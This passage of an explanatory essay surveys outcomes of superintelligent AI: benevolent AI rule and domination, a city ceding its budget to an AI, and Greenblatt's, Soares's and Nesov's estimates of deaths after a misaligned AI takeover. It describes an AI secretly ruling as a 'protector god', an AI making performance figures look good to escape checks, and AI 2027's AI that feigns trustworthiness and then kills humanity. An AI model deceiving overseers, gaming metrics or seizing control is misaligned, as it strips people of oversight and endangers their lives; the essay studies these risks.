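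The table compares what people could do under each ruler. Tegmark does not state every entry for the protector god, so some are inferences.

| Could a person... | Benevolent dictator | Protector god |
|---|---|---|
| know who rules? | Yes | No; many doubt that the AI exists |
| move somewhere with different rules? | Yes, except from prison | As far as human laws allow |
| have as many children as they like? | No | As far as human laws allow |
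| make weapons? | No | Yes, but the AI may quietly prevent a disaster |
| get a cure for any disease? | Yes | Only if people have found one |
| discover something new? | Only what the AI already knows | Yes, as far as they can tell |
| remove the ruler? | No | No |

### Why losing influence might be a harm in itself

Even if the dictator never made a mistake and never changed, the philosopher Philip Pettit would still call its subjects unfree, because he thinks freedom requires that nobody have unchecked power over you, even power they never use. A slave with a kind master may do as they please, but only because the master allows it. In Pettit's definition, quoted in *Digital Domination* (2025), one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere "with impunity and at will" in certain choices the other could make.

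By this definition, both of Tegmark's AIs dominate everyone. The dictator would still dominate them if it removed all the bracelets, as long as it could put them back on. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) likewise concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence dominates people who have no effective way to contest what it does.

The AI's better judgment does not by itself give it the right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better has the right to give orders. A doctor may know that you should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to lock you up until you do. Similarly, people may have good reason to listen to a superintelligence without being obliged to obey it.

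People may also value making their own decisions, including bad ones. Many parents would let a grown child choose a hopeless career even if they were sure it was a mistake and could prevent it. In the dictator's world, people can still climb rocks and rediscover scientific laws, but Tegmark writes that "everyone knows that there is no true challenge". But a right to make your own mistakes hardly justifies a civilization's wars and famines, which mostly hurt people who did not choose them.

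Influence also protects people if the ruler fails them, as the variations on Bostrom's model showed, but that makes it valuable as insurance, not in itself. Evidence that the AI was reliable would weaken the insurance argument but not Pettit's.

### Why it might not be

Nobody controls the course of civilization now. People are born into an economy and a climate they did not choose, and a single vote in a large country almost never decides anything. An ordinary person ruled by the benevolent dictator would therefore lose very little control over the world, and might gain a good deal of control over their own life.

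Pettit could reply that the weather is not a master, because nobody can use it at will to make you obey. Although one person has little influence, people together have abolished legal slavery and phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Under the AI dictator, no number of people could do anything comparable if it objected.

A wiser ruler might also serve people better. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against rule by the wise partly because no group had ever shown that it knew enough. Rost notes that a superintelligence might know enough, so the objection would need another basis. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought an authority was legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People don't have to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. An AI that ended poverty and disease would seem to meet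 this standard, provided people could still tell what it had done and what would have happened without it.

Nesov (2025) argues in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* that a superintelligence need not reduce people's agency. The laws of physics govern everything you do, and your actions happen only through them, yet you still make decisions. In the same way, a superintelligence could know what you were going to do, or even do it for you, without making the decision any less yours.

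Nesov sees a greater danger in a superintelligence that changes the person. People's choices depend heavily on what happens to them, so an AI that arranged their experiences could lead them to almost any choice. Nesov therefore considers all the lives a person might have lived and leaves out those in which, for example, something rewrites their brain. The person's decisions across the remaining lives show what they would legitimately choose. An AI that substituted its own answer would no longer be working out the person's choice, just as a computer that departs from a program is no longer running that program. In this sense, Nesov argues, people remain necessary for working out what they want.

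The comparison with physics shows that people can be predictable without being powerless. A friend may know what you will order at a restaurant, but you still make the choice. However, people have influence only if choosing differently would change what happens. In the physical world it generally does, since your arm goes up if you decide to raise it. Under the benevolent dictator, it does not when people choose something the dictator forbids. Nesov accepts that a superintelligence may ignore people, "just as the physical world may send a giant asteroid". The argument therefore shows that a superintelligence could leave people their influence, but not that it will. It also allows for people who exist only in the superintelligence's imagination, which many readers would not count as survival.

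### An obedient AI can change what people want

One commenter objected to Nesov's view, saying that people who defer to an AI may never develop skills such as controlling their short-term urges. Nesov replied that the essay was disputing a different claim, that people naturally become unnecessary in a world that keeps them around. The commenter's objection could also apply to people who defer to an AI that doesn't rule them.

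*Position: Intent-aligned AI Systems Must Optimize for Agency Preservation* (2024) similarly warns that an AI may do exactly what people intend and never deceive them, but still influence what they intend next. If people gradually leave more to it, they will have wanted each step. The paper therefore proposes that developers make preserving people's long-term agency a separate goal. An earlier 2023 version also proposed that AI systems increasingly judge whether people are losing agency. But people who cannot check the AI's other decisions would have to trust this judgment too.

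Some early evidence about present systems comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential for disempowerment, though the rate was substantially higher on personal subjects such as relationships. In some cases Claude wrote an entire personal message and the user apparently sent it word for word. Potential for disempowerment became more common over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of it.

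The study measured potential rather than lasting loss of ability, and a person who relies on a chatbot is far from a civilization that can't change course. The ratings are still a bad sign, because an AI that learned from approval could learn to take over people's decisions, and people might be grateful for it.

### A city hands over its budget

Suppose a city lets an AI draft its budget. At first, the council's staff check every draft and change parts of it. The budgets get better each year, so the roads last longer, the schools improve and taxes fall slightly. After ten years, nobody on the staff can follow the forecasts behind the budgets. After twenty, everyone who knew how to write a budget has retired, and the council approves the AI's draft at every annual vote.

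Legally, the AI only gives advice. Wisconsin's Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in 2016, when it let judges consult a program that predicts reoffending but not let it determine the sentence. Rost points out that this distinction works while judges can still form their own opinion. The council can no longer form its own, so in practice the AI decides.

Raz's defenders might say that residents can judge the results, roughly as legislators judge central banks. Legislators may know less than the bankers about interest rates, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others can make up for it. Rost argues that under a far more intelligent AI these checks would all weaken together, because each depends on somebody being able to evaluate the AI's work. The city could look at exam results or hospital waiting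 times, but the AI would know better than anyone how to make such figures look good. After twenty years, nobody could say how well the council would have done without the AI.

Much depends on whether the council can take the job back. In an invented example, the council's own budgets score 100 and the AI's score 120, but each year there is a 1% chance that the AI goes wrong, after which its budgets score only 50. If the handover is irrevocable, the expected score falls below 100 after about 34 years and keeps falling toward 50.

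Now suppose that the handover ends every four years unless the council renews it, and that if the council notices a fault, it can repair or replace the AI at once. The long-run results depend on how often the council notices a fault.

| At each renewal, the council notices a fault | Share of years with bad budgets | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 2% | 119 |
| One time in four | 12% | 111 |
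| Never | Nearly all | About 50 |

On these assumptions, the city gains from the handover as long as faults last less than about 40 years on average, so even clumsy oversight is enough. But the right to revoke the handover is useless if nobody can tell when to use it, or if the AI's first mistake ruins the city.

Someone who cares only about welfare should therefore accept the handover if the city can really reverse it, and should refuse a permanent one if they care about the long run. Pettit would mostly agree, because residents who can take the budget back are not at the AI's mercy. The two views differ if the AI never goes wrong. Its budgets would then score 120 forever, so a permanent handover would be better for welfare, but Pettit would still object. However, residents who can't check the AI can't know that it will never go wrong.

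In practice, the dispute is mostly about how much to spend on keeping the ability to take back control. Suppose the city spends 3 points a year on staff who can still write a budget. After fifty good years, someone who sees influence only as insurance might end this spending, while someone who values influence for its own sake would continue it. The stakes are also much higher for the whole world than for one city, because a city's residents can move away and the national government can step in. Neither would be possible if every government had made the same handover.

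### Keeping a way back

Governments can start by making any power they give an AI expire unless people renew it. The Roman Republic set such a limit on its dictators, who had full power in an emergency, but only to preserve the existing constitution and for at most six months. Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency ended, and Rost attributes restraint like that of Cincinnatus to conditions that would not hold for a superintelligence: the dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, belonged to their society and would have suffered for staying on.

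An expiry date on the AI's authority puts the burden on those who want to renew it. To keep renewal from becoming a formality, the city could write every tenth budget without the AI, or leave one district under human control for comparison. Rost also requires that people have the abilities they need to use an override. The city's council no longer meets this requirement once nobody can run the city without the AI. A second AI could help check the first, but people would then have to trust the second.

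Governments could also reserve some decisions for people, such as whether to renew the handover, who may vote, what the law punishes and how many children people may have. The reason for reserving these decisions has to be that people have a right to make them, even if an AI would make them better. Otherwise, an AI that does everything better will always seem to have a good case for taking over one more task.

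The limits must also be binding. In the European Union, national parliaments can object that a proposed law goes beyond what the Union needs to decide. If enough parliaments object within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the proposal but may keep it unchanged. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew it, but cited a lack of political support and did not accept their objections.

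Public rules on how AI systems treat human choice could apply long before superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish documents that describe how their models should behave, but the companies can rewrite them. Laws could require an AI to tell people when it is trying to change their minds, which would rule out a protector god. They could also require developers to measure users' ability to decide for themselves separately from their satisfaction. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users gave higher approval ratings to those that risked weakening this ability, so a developer looking only at ratings would have been misled.

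## A misaligned AI keeps some humans alive, as in a zoo

A benevolent AI keeps people alive because its makers made it care about them. A misaligned AI might also keep some people alive, as in Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, but Conn's one-line summary of that scenario gives no reason why it would. AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether a misaligned AI is likely to have such a reason. They mostly assume that a takeover has happened and ask what happens to people next. The probabilities below are also conditional on a takeover, except where noted.

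### Why an indifferent AI would kill everyone

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would still have a use for energy, and living things contain a lot of it. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting sunlight there for a day. Space contains far more energy than Earth, but the AI can use both. If it surrounds the sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth freezes even if the AI never touches anyone.

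Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival. He thinks killing them would be easier for an AI than watching them forever. A commenter replied that assigning several superintelligent guards to each person would take few resources compared with keeping that person fed. That seems right for an AI in complete control, but an AI still fighting for control may not be able to spare the guards.

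People often object that humans have not killed all the cows. Soares answers that humans keep cows because they can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful. When cars replaced horses, the number of horses fell sharply, and those that remain are alive because some people enjoy having them around. On this view, people would survive only if the AI enjoyed having them around, and Soares thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

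### The price of sparing people

In a comment on Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this but objected that it contained no quantities. He guessed that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Most of that gain would come from speed. An AI that built factories as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping the Earth livable might slow it down by about a month.

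Even a month's delay reduces an AI's cosmic resources, meaning the matter and energy in the part of the universe that Earth's descendants could reach. That region contains about 4 billion galaxies, according to a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so some of these galaxies move out of reach while an AI waits. Nesov (2025) discusses the competition for these galaxies in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, and in a comment puts the loss at one galaxy for every few years of delay. At that rate, a year's delay loses about a third of a galaxy, less than a ten-billionth of the total.

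Christiano pointed out that people spend far more than a trillionth of their income on things they barely care about. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Because sparing people would take so few of an AI's resources, even a very slight preference about whether they live or die could matter more than whatever the AI would gain by killing them.

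Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, replies that an AI would not leave Earth its sunlight just because doing so would take few resources. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's light, so an AI could leave a gap in its solar collectors and lose only that share. Yudkowsky compares this to Bernard Arnault, who will not send you $77 even though it is the same share of his $170 billion fortune.

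But Arnault has good reason to refuse. Sending $77 to each of the world's 8 billion people would cost him more than $600 billion, over three times what he has. Humanity as a whole would be asking the AI only once. The comparison is fairer if the AI also cares just as slightly about billions of other things, which nobody can rule out.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt restated the argument that an AI could spare people using few resources as a set of probabilities, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, but he lays out each step. He agrees with Soares that an AI with no motive to spare people would kill them all. He also agrees with Christiano that keeping people alive would take few resources. He estimates that it would probably delay industrial growth by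 less than a month and would use well under a billionth of cosmic resources.

Greenblatt first considers deaths from industrial expansion. He thinks it 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because somebody else would reward them for it. He puts the chance that a slight motive fails to save people at about 20%. The chance that the AIs have such a motive and it saves people is therefore 68% (85% × 80%), which he rounds to 70%.

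He then allows perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care a good deal more about people, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on them, which would overcome most of the obstacles. This lowers the 20% to about 15%. He also allows that some AIs may not want to grow quickly at all. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

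The AIs might also actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, for instance because training left them with odd wishes about humans. Or they might kill people during the takeover, to make it more likely to succeed or to keep the power they had gained. A slight wish to spare people would do little to prevent either.

| Cause of death | Chance that everyone dies | Deaths in total |
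|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people on average |
| AIs that want to kill or alter people | 4% | Many people die in 8% of cases |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not kill everyone | 5% | About 25% of people on average |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people on average |

If the three causes are independent, the chance of extinction is between 22% and 23%, which Greenblatt rounds up to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds roughly 26 percentage points, bringing the expected death toll to about half of everyone alive.

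Greenblatt's 50% may be an average of futures in which few people die and futures in which nearly everyone does, and may not describe any likely future itself. People who saw the oceans heating up would probably fight back, and an AI that had to defeat them might go on to kill nearly everyone.

### Other people's numbers

The estimate depends mostly on the 85% chance that the AI would care at least slightly about people. One reader who accepted the structure of the argument put that chance at no more than 10–15%. At 15%, the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough to keep some humans alive falls from about 70% to 12%. This reader thought that developers skilled enough to give an AI real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover as well. The reader also thought that if something related to people did get into the AI's goals, the more likely result would be crude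 simulated humans who praised the AI around the clock.

In the discussion under the forum version of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt based the 85% on two possible reasons for AIs to keep people alive. He gave about a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to devote a ten-billionth of their resources to people. He gave about a 75% chance that outsiders would make it worthwhile, provided that the AIs respond to such offers and nobody offers more for some other outcome. If the two were independent and the conditions always held, the chance of at least one would be 84%. But Greenblatt agreed that they are correlated, and the conditions may well fail, so 85% now looks high even on his own figures. He also raised to about 35% his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity.

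Greenblatt had earlier revised his estimate in the other direction. In 2023 he gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people, and he later cut this to 20%. One commenter said they never knew how seriously to take such percentages. They are useful mainly for finding the step two people disagree about, which here is nearly always whether the AI would care slightly about humans and whether that would be enough to keep them alive.

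### Why slight concern might not save anyone

An AI that slightly prefers to keep humans alive might still give them no resources. One commenter gave the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. This shopper spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a universe with people to the same universe without them, but prefer gaining one more galaxy to keeping people. A galaxy is a billionth or less of what the AI could have, but it may contain a hundred billion stars. Another commenter estimated that the matter needed to support one person could do as much computing in one second as all of today's computers do in 3 billion years.

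Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources however much that would buy. He argued that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, or exterminate aliens to get their planet. His critics saw this as a human habit of ignoring large numbers, which a superintelligence would probably not share. Nobody can test this yet, but the shopper example shows that knowing an AI "cares a little" isn't enough. People are much safer if the AI thinks killing them is wrong than if it merely weighs their survival against other uses for their atoms.

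An AI with the right kind of concern might still never act on it. Greenblatt concedes that people and organizations rarely do a good job on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work. A mining company whose managers are all fond of a rare frog may destroy the frog's only pond because it was nobody's job to check. An AI should keep better track of such things, but it would have to remember people before it began to heat the oceans.

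The AI might also be satisfied with something that only resembles people, as someone who wants a pet may be happy with a stuffed toy. Soares expects weak preferences about humans to become distorted, so that existing people would not be the best way to satisfy them. He compares this with people who love nature but would redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. *Niceness is unnatural*, another of his essays, argues that human kindness depends on so many details that a very different mind would probably develop something people would not recognize as kindness.

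Current language models are trained on human writing and often sound caring, which some commenters took as evidence against Soares's view. He answered that predicting how a caring person would sound is different from caring. His warning is fair, but it doesn't show that the models have no concern for people, and Greenblatt's argument requires only a little concern.

The AI might also be impatient. A month's delay is a small loss only for an AI that values the distant future almost as much as the present. If the AI cares 1% less about each year than about the one before, it loses about 0.08% of everything it wants by waiting a month, which is more than 800,000 times a billionth. Greenblatt notes that most impatient AIs would also have less reason to take over, since much of what they wanted would have lost its value by the time they won. They would be more willing to make deals with people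 instead.

Patience can also help people by giving an AI a reason to leave them some of what they produce. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI that is misaligned, greedy and far stronger than humans, who can neither punish it nor escape. If it takes everything they produce, they have no reason to produce more than they need to survive. A patient AI therefore takes only part, and may pay in advance so that they keep working. The AI would keep people alive without caring about them, but only while they make something that it wants and can't get more cheaply from machines.

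Christiano worries most about competition between AIs. AIs as a group would lose almost nothing from a few days' delay, but an AI that falls a few days behind a rival could lose much of its share of resources. Several AIs might therefore kill people even if each would prefer to spare them, because none would risk slowing down first. They could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, which might be easier for superintelligences than for governments. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, so he doubts a long struggle over resources would occur.

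### Payment from other powers

An AI that doesn't care about people might still spare them for a reward. In the simplest case, the AI could later meet an alien civilization that is willing to trade for living humans. A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each do something for the other because they predict that the other will do the same. For example, a distant civilization that had kept control of its own AI might use some of its resources to give AIs elsewhere what they want, provided those AIs spared their makers. An AI might also spare people because it suspects that it is in a simulation whose creators reward good behavior.

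Greenblatt estimated that such compensation accounts for about 60% of his hope that AIs would have a slight motive to spare people. Because keeping humans alive takes so few resources, only a small fraction of all civilizations would have to offer it.

His critics doubted that the buyers would want what people want. Some aliens might pay for humans to live freely. Others might prefer a perfect frozen copy, or what one commenter called "a pretty nice zoo" that also served other purposes. An AI that did not yet know who the buyers would be could scan everyone's brain, kill them and sell the scans later. Soares considers the whole outcome oddly specific and "death-flavored", partly because the aliens might distort people's minds before reviving them.

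Another commenter found it undignified to rely on helpful aliens. That is no reason to think the aliens don't exist, but people can do very little to make them exist or to influence what they trade for.

### What counts as being kept alive

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. In the "race" ending, a company keeps using an AI that its own researchers suspect is misaligned. By 2029 the AI's successor runs almost everything, most diseases have cures and poverty has ended. Confidence in it grows with each week that it does nothing treacherous. In 2030 it decides that people are in the way of its factories and kills them. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival".

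By 2035, laboratories and data centers cover the Earth. Some of the buildings contain bioengineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. These creatures look at reports of the AI's work all day and excitedly approve of everything.

*AI 2027* says in a footnote that "arguably" only a few people died, because the AI kept the scans. That depends on whether anyone ever runs the scans and on whether a person can survive being uploaded, which most philosophers who answered the 2020 survey would deny. The table applies the definitions from Greenblatt's estimate to several things an AI might keep.

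| What the AI keeps | Do living people survive? |
|---|---|
| People in shelters on a ruined Earth | Yes |
| Uploads of people who agreed to it | Yes |
| Uploads of people it did not ask | Only if they would not mind after thinking about it |
| Scans that it never runs | No |
| People whose brains it rewired to adore it | No |
| Newly bred creatures that resemble humans | No |

The third row is the most problematic. Some commenters thought most people would come to prefer life as an upload once they understood it, so an AI might reasonably upload them without asking. Others thought many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens. An AI could therefore believe it had saved everyone, even though many of those people, if asked beforehand, would have said it was about to kill them.

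The story also shows that an AI won't necessarily keep people alive just because doing so takes few resources. Its AI delays its takeover to make success more certain, and according to a footnote, a few years' delay loses only a "tiny sliver" of the reachable universe. According to another footnote, the AI could preserve the Earth if the planet mattered to it, and get its materials from Mercury and the asteroids instead. It could spare people just as easily, but it has almost no concern for what they want. People live comfortably until a few months before the end, so their comfort under the AI is poor evidence that it intends to keep them alive.

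### A good life on a sliver of the universe

Nesov expects a better outcome than either a zoo or a memory bank. On the current path, Nesov thinks, people will probably survive and live as well as modest resources allow, but never gain more resources. Nesov calls this permanent disempowerment and regards it as the baseline.

The argument assumes that AIs end up at least slightly concerned for humanity, perhaps because they were trained on human writing. Nesov compares this with how people would probably treat a civilization of intelligent octopuses. People would not want to let it die out if they could save it safely and with few resources, even if they had no use for it.

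Being of no use to a superintelligence might even protect humans from mistreatment. Farm animals suffer mainly because people want meat, milk and eggs, and cruelty often makes these cheaper. A superintelligence needs nothing from humans, so it has no similar reason to make their lives worse. Once it has decided to keep them, giving them good medicine and good government takes hardly any extra resources. If Nesov is right, the zoo in Tegmark's scenario is an unlikely middle case, since an AI that cared enough to keep people would also keep them well. But this holds only if the AI cares about what people want. An AI that kept them as specimens, or to please an alien customer, might have reasons to keep them in conditions they hated.

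Greenblatt estimates that a misaligned AI would lose far less by giving humanity an entire star than through the initial delay. A star like the sun would provide about 2 billion times as much light as now reaches the Earth. It would also be one of perhaps 400 quintillion reachable stars, if each reachable galaxy has about a hundred billion. People living around that star could be immensely rich by present standards while owning only a tiny fraction of what is reachable.

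Nesov thinks the limit would eventually harm the surviving humans. A mind can do only so much computing with a given amount of matter, so no human could ever grow to match the strongest AIs. After the stars burn out, a small store of resources would also run out sooner than a large one, ending lives that could have continued. Someone who takes the person-affecting view can regard most of this as a minor loss, because one star would be enough for everyone now alive for a very long time. Under Bostrom's definition, the loss could still be an existential catastrophe.

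In the comments, Nesov put about 20% on extinction and 2% on humanity getting a large share of cosmic resources, which leaves nearly 80% for outcomes in between. These figures are not directly comparable with Greenblatt's because they cover the current path as a whole and do not assume a takeover. Nesov also defines survival more loosely than Greenblatt, who would count everyone as dead if a very stingy AI let them die and later rebuilt humanity from genetic data and internet archives. Nesov says this would kill the people now living but preserve "the future of humanity".

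Nesov's optimism also depends on the possibility that the first AGIs will realize they don't know how to align a superintelligence with themselves either, and will therefore stop anyone from building one, perhaps for decades. The superintelligence that eventually arrived would then be more likely to share the values of AIs that had learned from human writing. One commenter expected any real AGI to build one anyway, because he or she saw no sign that it would put its present values above those of a smarter successor.

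### What the survival rate changes

Greenblatt doesn't think his estimate should change what most people do. If misaligned AIs took over, people would lose their influence and most of the future whether 25% or 90% of them died, so the main task is still to prevent a takeover. Christiano agreed that a 10% chance of billions of deaths is already unacceptable. Soares disagreed with both of them about the odds but welcomed this conclusion, adding that people would at best end up as "something like zoo animals".

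The survival rate matters more to someone who cares mainly about people now alive. In Bostrom's model, a takeover that killed half of humanity and gave the rest long lives would count very differently from one that killed everyone. The survival rate also matters for what researchers tell the public. A commenter on Soares's post argued that most people care far more about whether their families will die than about distant galaxies. The commenter compared telling them that death is nearly certain, if it isn't, to telling them that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares replied that his post covered only an indifferent AI, and added a sentence saying so.

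Some measures could save lives even if they failed to prevent a takeover. Greenblatt mentions that stopping earlier, unsuccessful attempts would prevent the deaths they cause. Developers could also try to give AIs a firm rule against killing people, in case their other goals turned out wrong. If Soares is right, instilling that rule would be nearly as hard as full alignment, but if Greenblatt is right, even partial success might save billions of people.

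Nesov argues for a long pause. If AGI arrives within ten years, humanity will probably get only a tiny share of the universe. If people waited, perhaps even for 1,000 years, they might learn to build AI without giving up the rest. They would lose one galaxy for every few years of delay, so a 1,000-year pause would mean losing a few hundred galaxies out of 4 billion, or less than a ten-millionth.

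The usual objection is that something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Nesov answers that nearly all the other serious risks over such a period are also man-made, and that a world able to enforce a lasting pause on AI could probably control those too. Opponents therefore can't claim that a pause is impossibly hard to coordinate while also assuming that a world which managed one would fall to another man-made disaster. This reply is good but incomplete, because inspectors who can find large data centers may not be able to find a small laboratory that makes a dangerous virus, and governments that agree about AI may still go to war over something else.

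Some people would die during the pause whom superintelligence might have saved. Nesov points out that they could have their bodies frozen in the hope of later revival, and takes how few people choose this as a sign that few want life extension that badly. But most people who refuse probably just doubt that it works, as one commenter did. Without a cure for aging, a 1,000-year pause would outlast everyone now alive, so the case for it depends almost entirely on the interests of people not yet born.

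## Survivors hold out in bunkers

The people in Tegmark's zoo are alive because an AI decided to keep them. A few people might also survive a catastrophe because it never reached their shelter, submarine or remote valley. Their options afterwards would depend mostly on what remained outside.

### The bunker at OpenAI

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was explaining his plans to some new researchers when he said, "Once we all get into the bunker". One of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," Sutskever replied, and added that going into it would be optional.

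The journalist Karen Hao tells this story in her book *Empire of AI*, and Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) reported it for Fortune in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*. The evidence for the exact words is thin, because Hao attributes them to one researcher who was there, according to the excerpt that The Atlantic published, as quoted on Slashdot. Two other people told Hao that Sutskever often mentioned a bunker, so it was probably more than a single joke. But Hao's sources describe only talk of a bunker, and Hetzner and Ivanova got no reply from Sutskever or OpenAI.

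Sutskever wanted the bunker to protect the scientists from other people, because he expected governments everywhere to want the technology they had built. It would be much less useful against an AGI that had taken over. In *Ilya the AI scientist shaping the world*, Sutskever said it was "pretty likely" that solar panels and data centers would cover the entire surface of the Earth, which would leave the people in the bunker with nowhere to come out.

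### What a refuge adds

*How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) examines proposals for refuges, places built to survive a global catastrophe and help with the recovery. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that a refuge permanently housing as few as 100 people would make human survival considerably more likely. Supporters point out that fewer than 100 founders first settled the Americas and Polynesia, though 100 people would need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth.

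Such a refuge would cost a lot for each life it saved. Its supporters justify the expense by counting the later generations that would never exist if everyone died. Most of this justification disappears on the person-affecting view that Bostrom used to work out when to launch superintelligence.

A refuge matters only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can help civilization recover when the survivors outside could not manage alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and the people inside have a 50% chance of surviving it. If the survivors outside would fail without them in 2% of the cases where both happen, the refuge makes the difference in one future out of a thousand.

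Beckstead found that many of the proposed catastrophes do either too much damage or too little for a refuge to matter.

| What the catastrophe does | Examples | What a refuge adds |
|---|---|---|
| Kills people in refuges too | Runaway AI, alien invasion | Very little |
| Leaves enough people and resources for a recovery | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Very little |
| Damages the environment for a very long time | Climate change, supernovae | Very little |
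| Stops most food production | Asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear winter | Possibly isolation |
| Breaks up the modern economy and political order | An unprecedented pandemic or world war | Possibly coordination |

Many places already work as refuges. According to figures from 2014 or earlier, Switzerland's shelters had room for its whole population and about a million more people, with enough food for four and a half months. American nuclear submarines carry crews of more than 100 and can stay underwater for over 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern technology. Not all of these groups could found a new population, because some submarine crews are all men, as were the first staff of Mount Weather, a US government bunker.

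In a food crisis, a refuge would hold only a tiny part of the world's remaining grain, livestock and fish, but it would have the advantage that only its occupants ate from its stores. Enough food to keep a million people alive for five years would last a billion people less than two days, so sharing food equally may save nobody. A secret, well-stocked refuge could avoid this. Beckstead points out that an armed group could also avoid it by seizing some grain elevators and refusing to share.

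After a social collapse, many farmers, hunters and engineers would probably still be alive but scattered. People in a refuge would have skills, food and tools in one place and would already be working together. Hanson suggested including real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers in refuges, because 100 people can't run an industrial society. Beckstead replies that many such people would survive outside anyway. Those outside might be less likely to rebuild an advanced civilization, though, if industry depends on unusual cultural habits that people in a refuge could preserve. He considers isolation and coordination the most promising benefits of refuges, but doubts that refuges would often be decisive.

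### How hard it is to kill everyone

Many people who doubt that AI will cause extinction reason that killing everyone is very hard. AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament who called killing all but 5,000 people "incredibly difficult". Many people live in harsh and remote places, where an AI might have no reason to pursue them, at least until they began to rebuild civilization.

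In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, describes how his team of three examined whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could do it through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They became less confident of this and concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. Even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.

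Vermeer's team thought an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human support so it could go on killing after society began to collapse. An AI that still relied on human power stations and chip factories could do enormous damage and then fail before it reached the last survivors.

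The team thought none of its scenarios could happen by accident, but it had studied familiar dangers. AISafety.info replies that a superintelligence in uncontested control could make the Earth uninhabitable by expanding its industry, without targeting anyone. Soares and Greenblatt also describe this danger.

In *AI 2027*, a fully independent robot economy would double in size in about a year. Suppose its power use started at today's human level of about 20 terawatts, doubled every year, and came from reactors or from solar collectors in space. By a rough calculation, in less than 13 years its waste heat would equal the 120,000 or so terawatts of sunlight the Earth absorbs, enough to warm the planet by something like 50°C. At the human economy's pace of one doubling every twenty years, reaching that level would take about 250 years. A bunker with five years of food would only postpone the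 deaths of the people in it.

An AI might also go looking for survivors. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this may be one reason the forecasters thought AI was more likely than nuclear war or disease to kill everyone.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The forecasters had to estimate whether at least 5,000 people would still be alive on a given date, such as 2100. If 6,000 people were living in remote valleys that year, that would count as survival, even if machines covered the valleys a decade later. The argument that killing everyone is hard is therefore fairly good evidence that a catastrophe would leave survivors at first, but much weaker evidence that they would last.

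### Who or what is still outside

A refuge is most useful if no hostile AI is left when people come out. For example, a limited AI system might give a false warning that starts a nuclear war, or a terrorist might use AI to help cause a pandemic. Afterwards, no AI would be working against the survivors, and Beckstead's analysis would apply much as it does to any other war or pandemic. Rebuilding might take centuries, but the survivors' descendants could regain full influence over their civilization.

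A misaligned AI might also try to take over and fail. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks this is more likely than *AI 2027* implies. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they were, even though its world has cured cancer by 2029.

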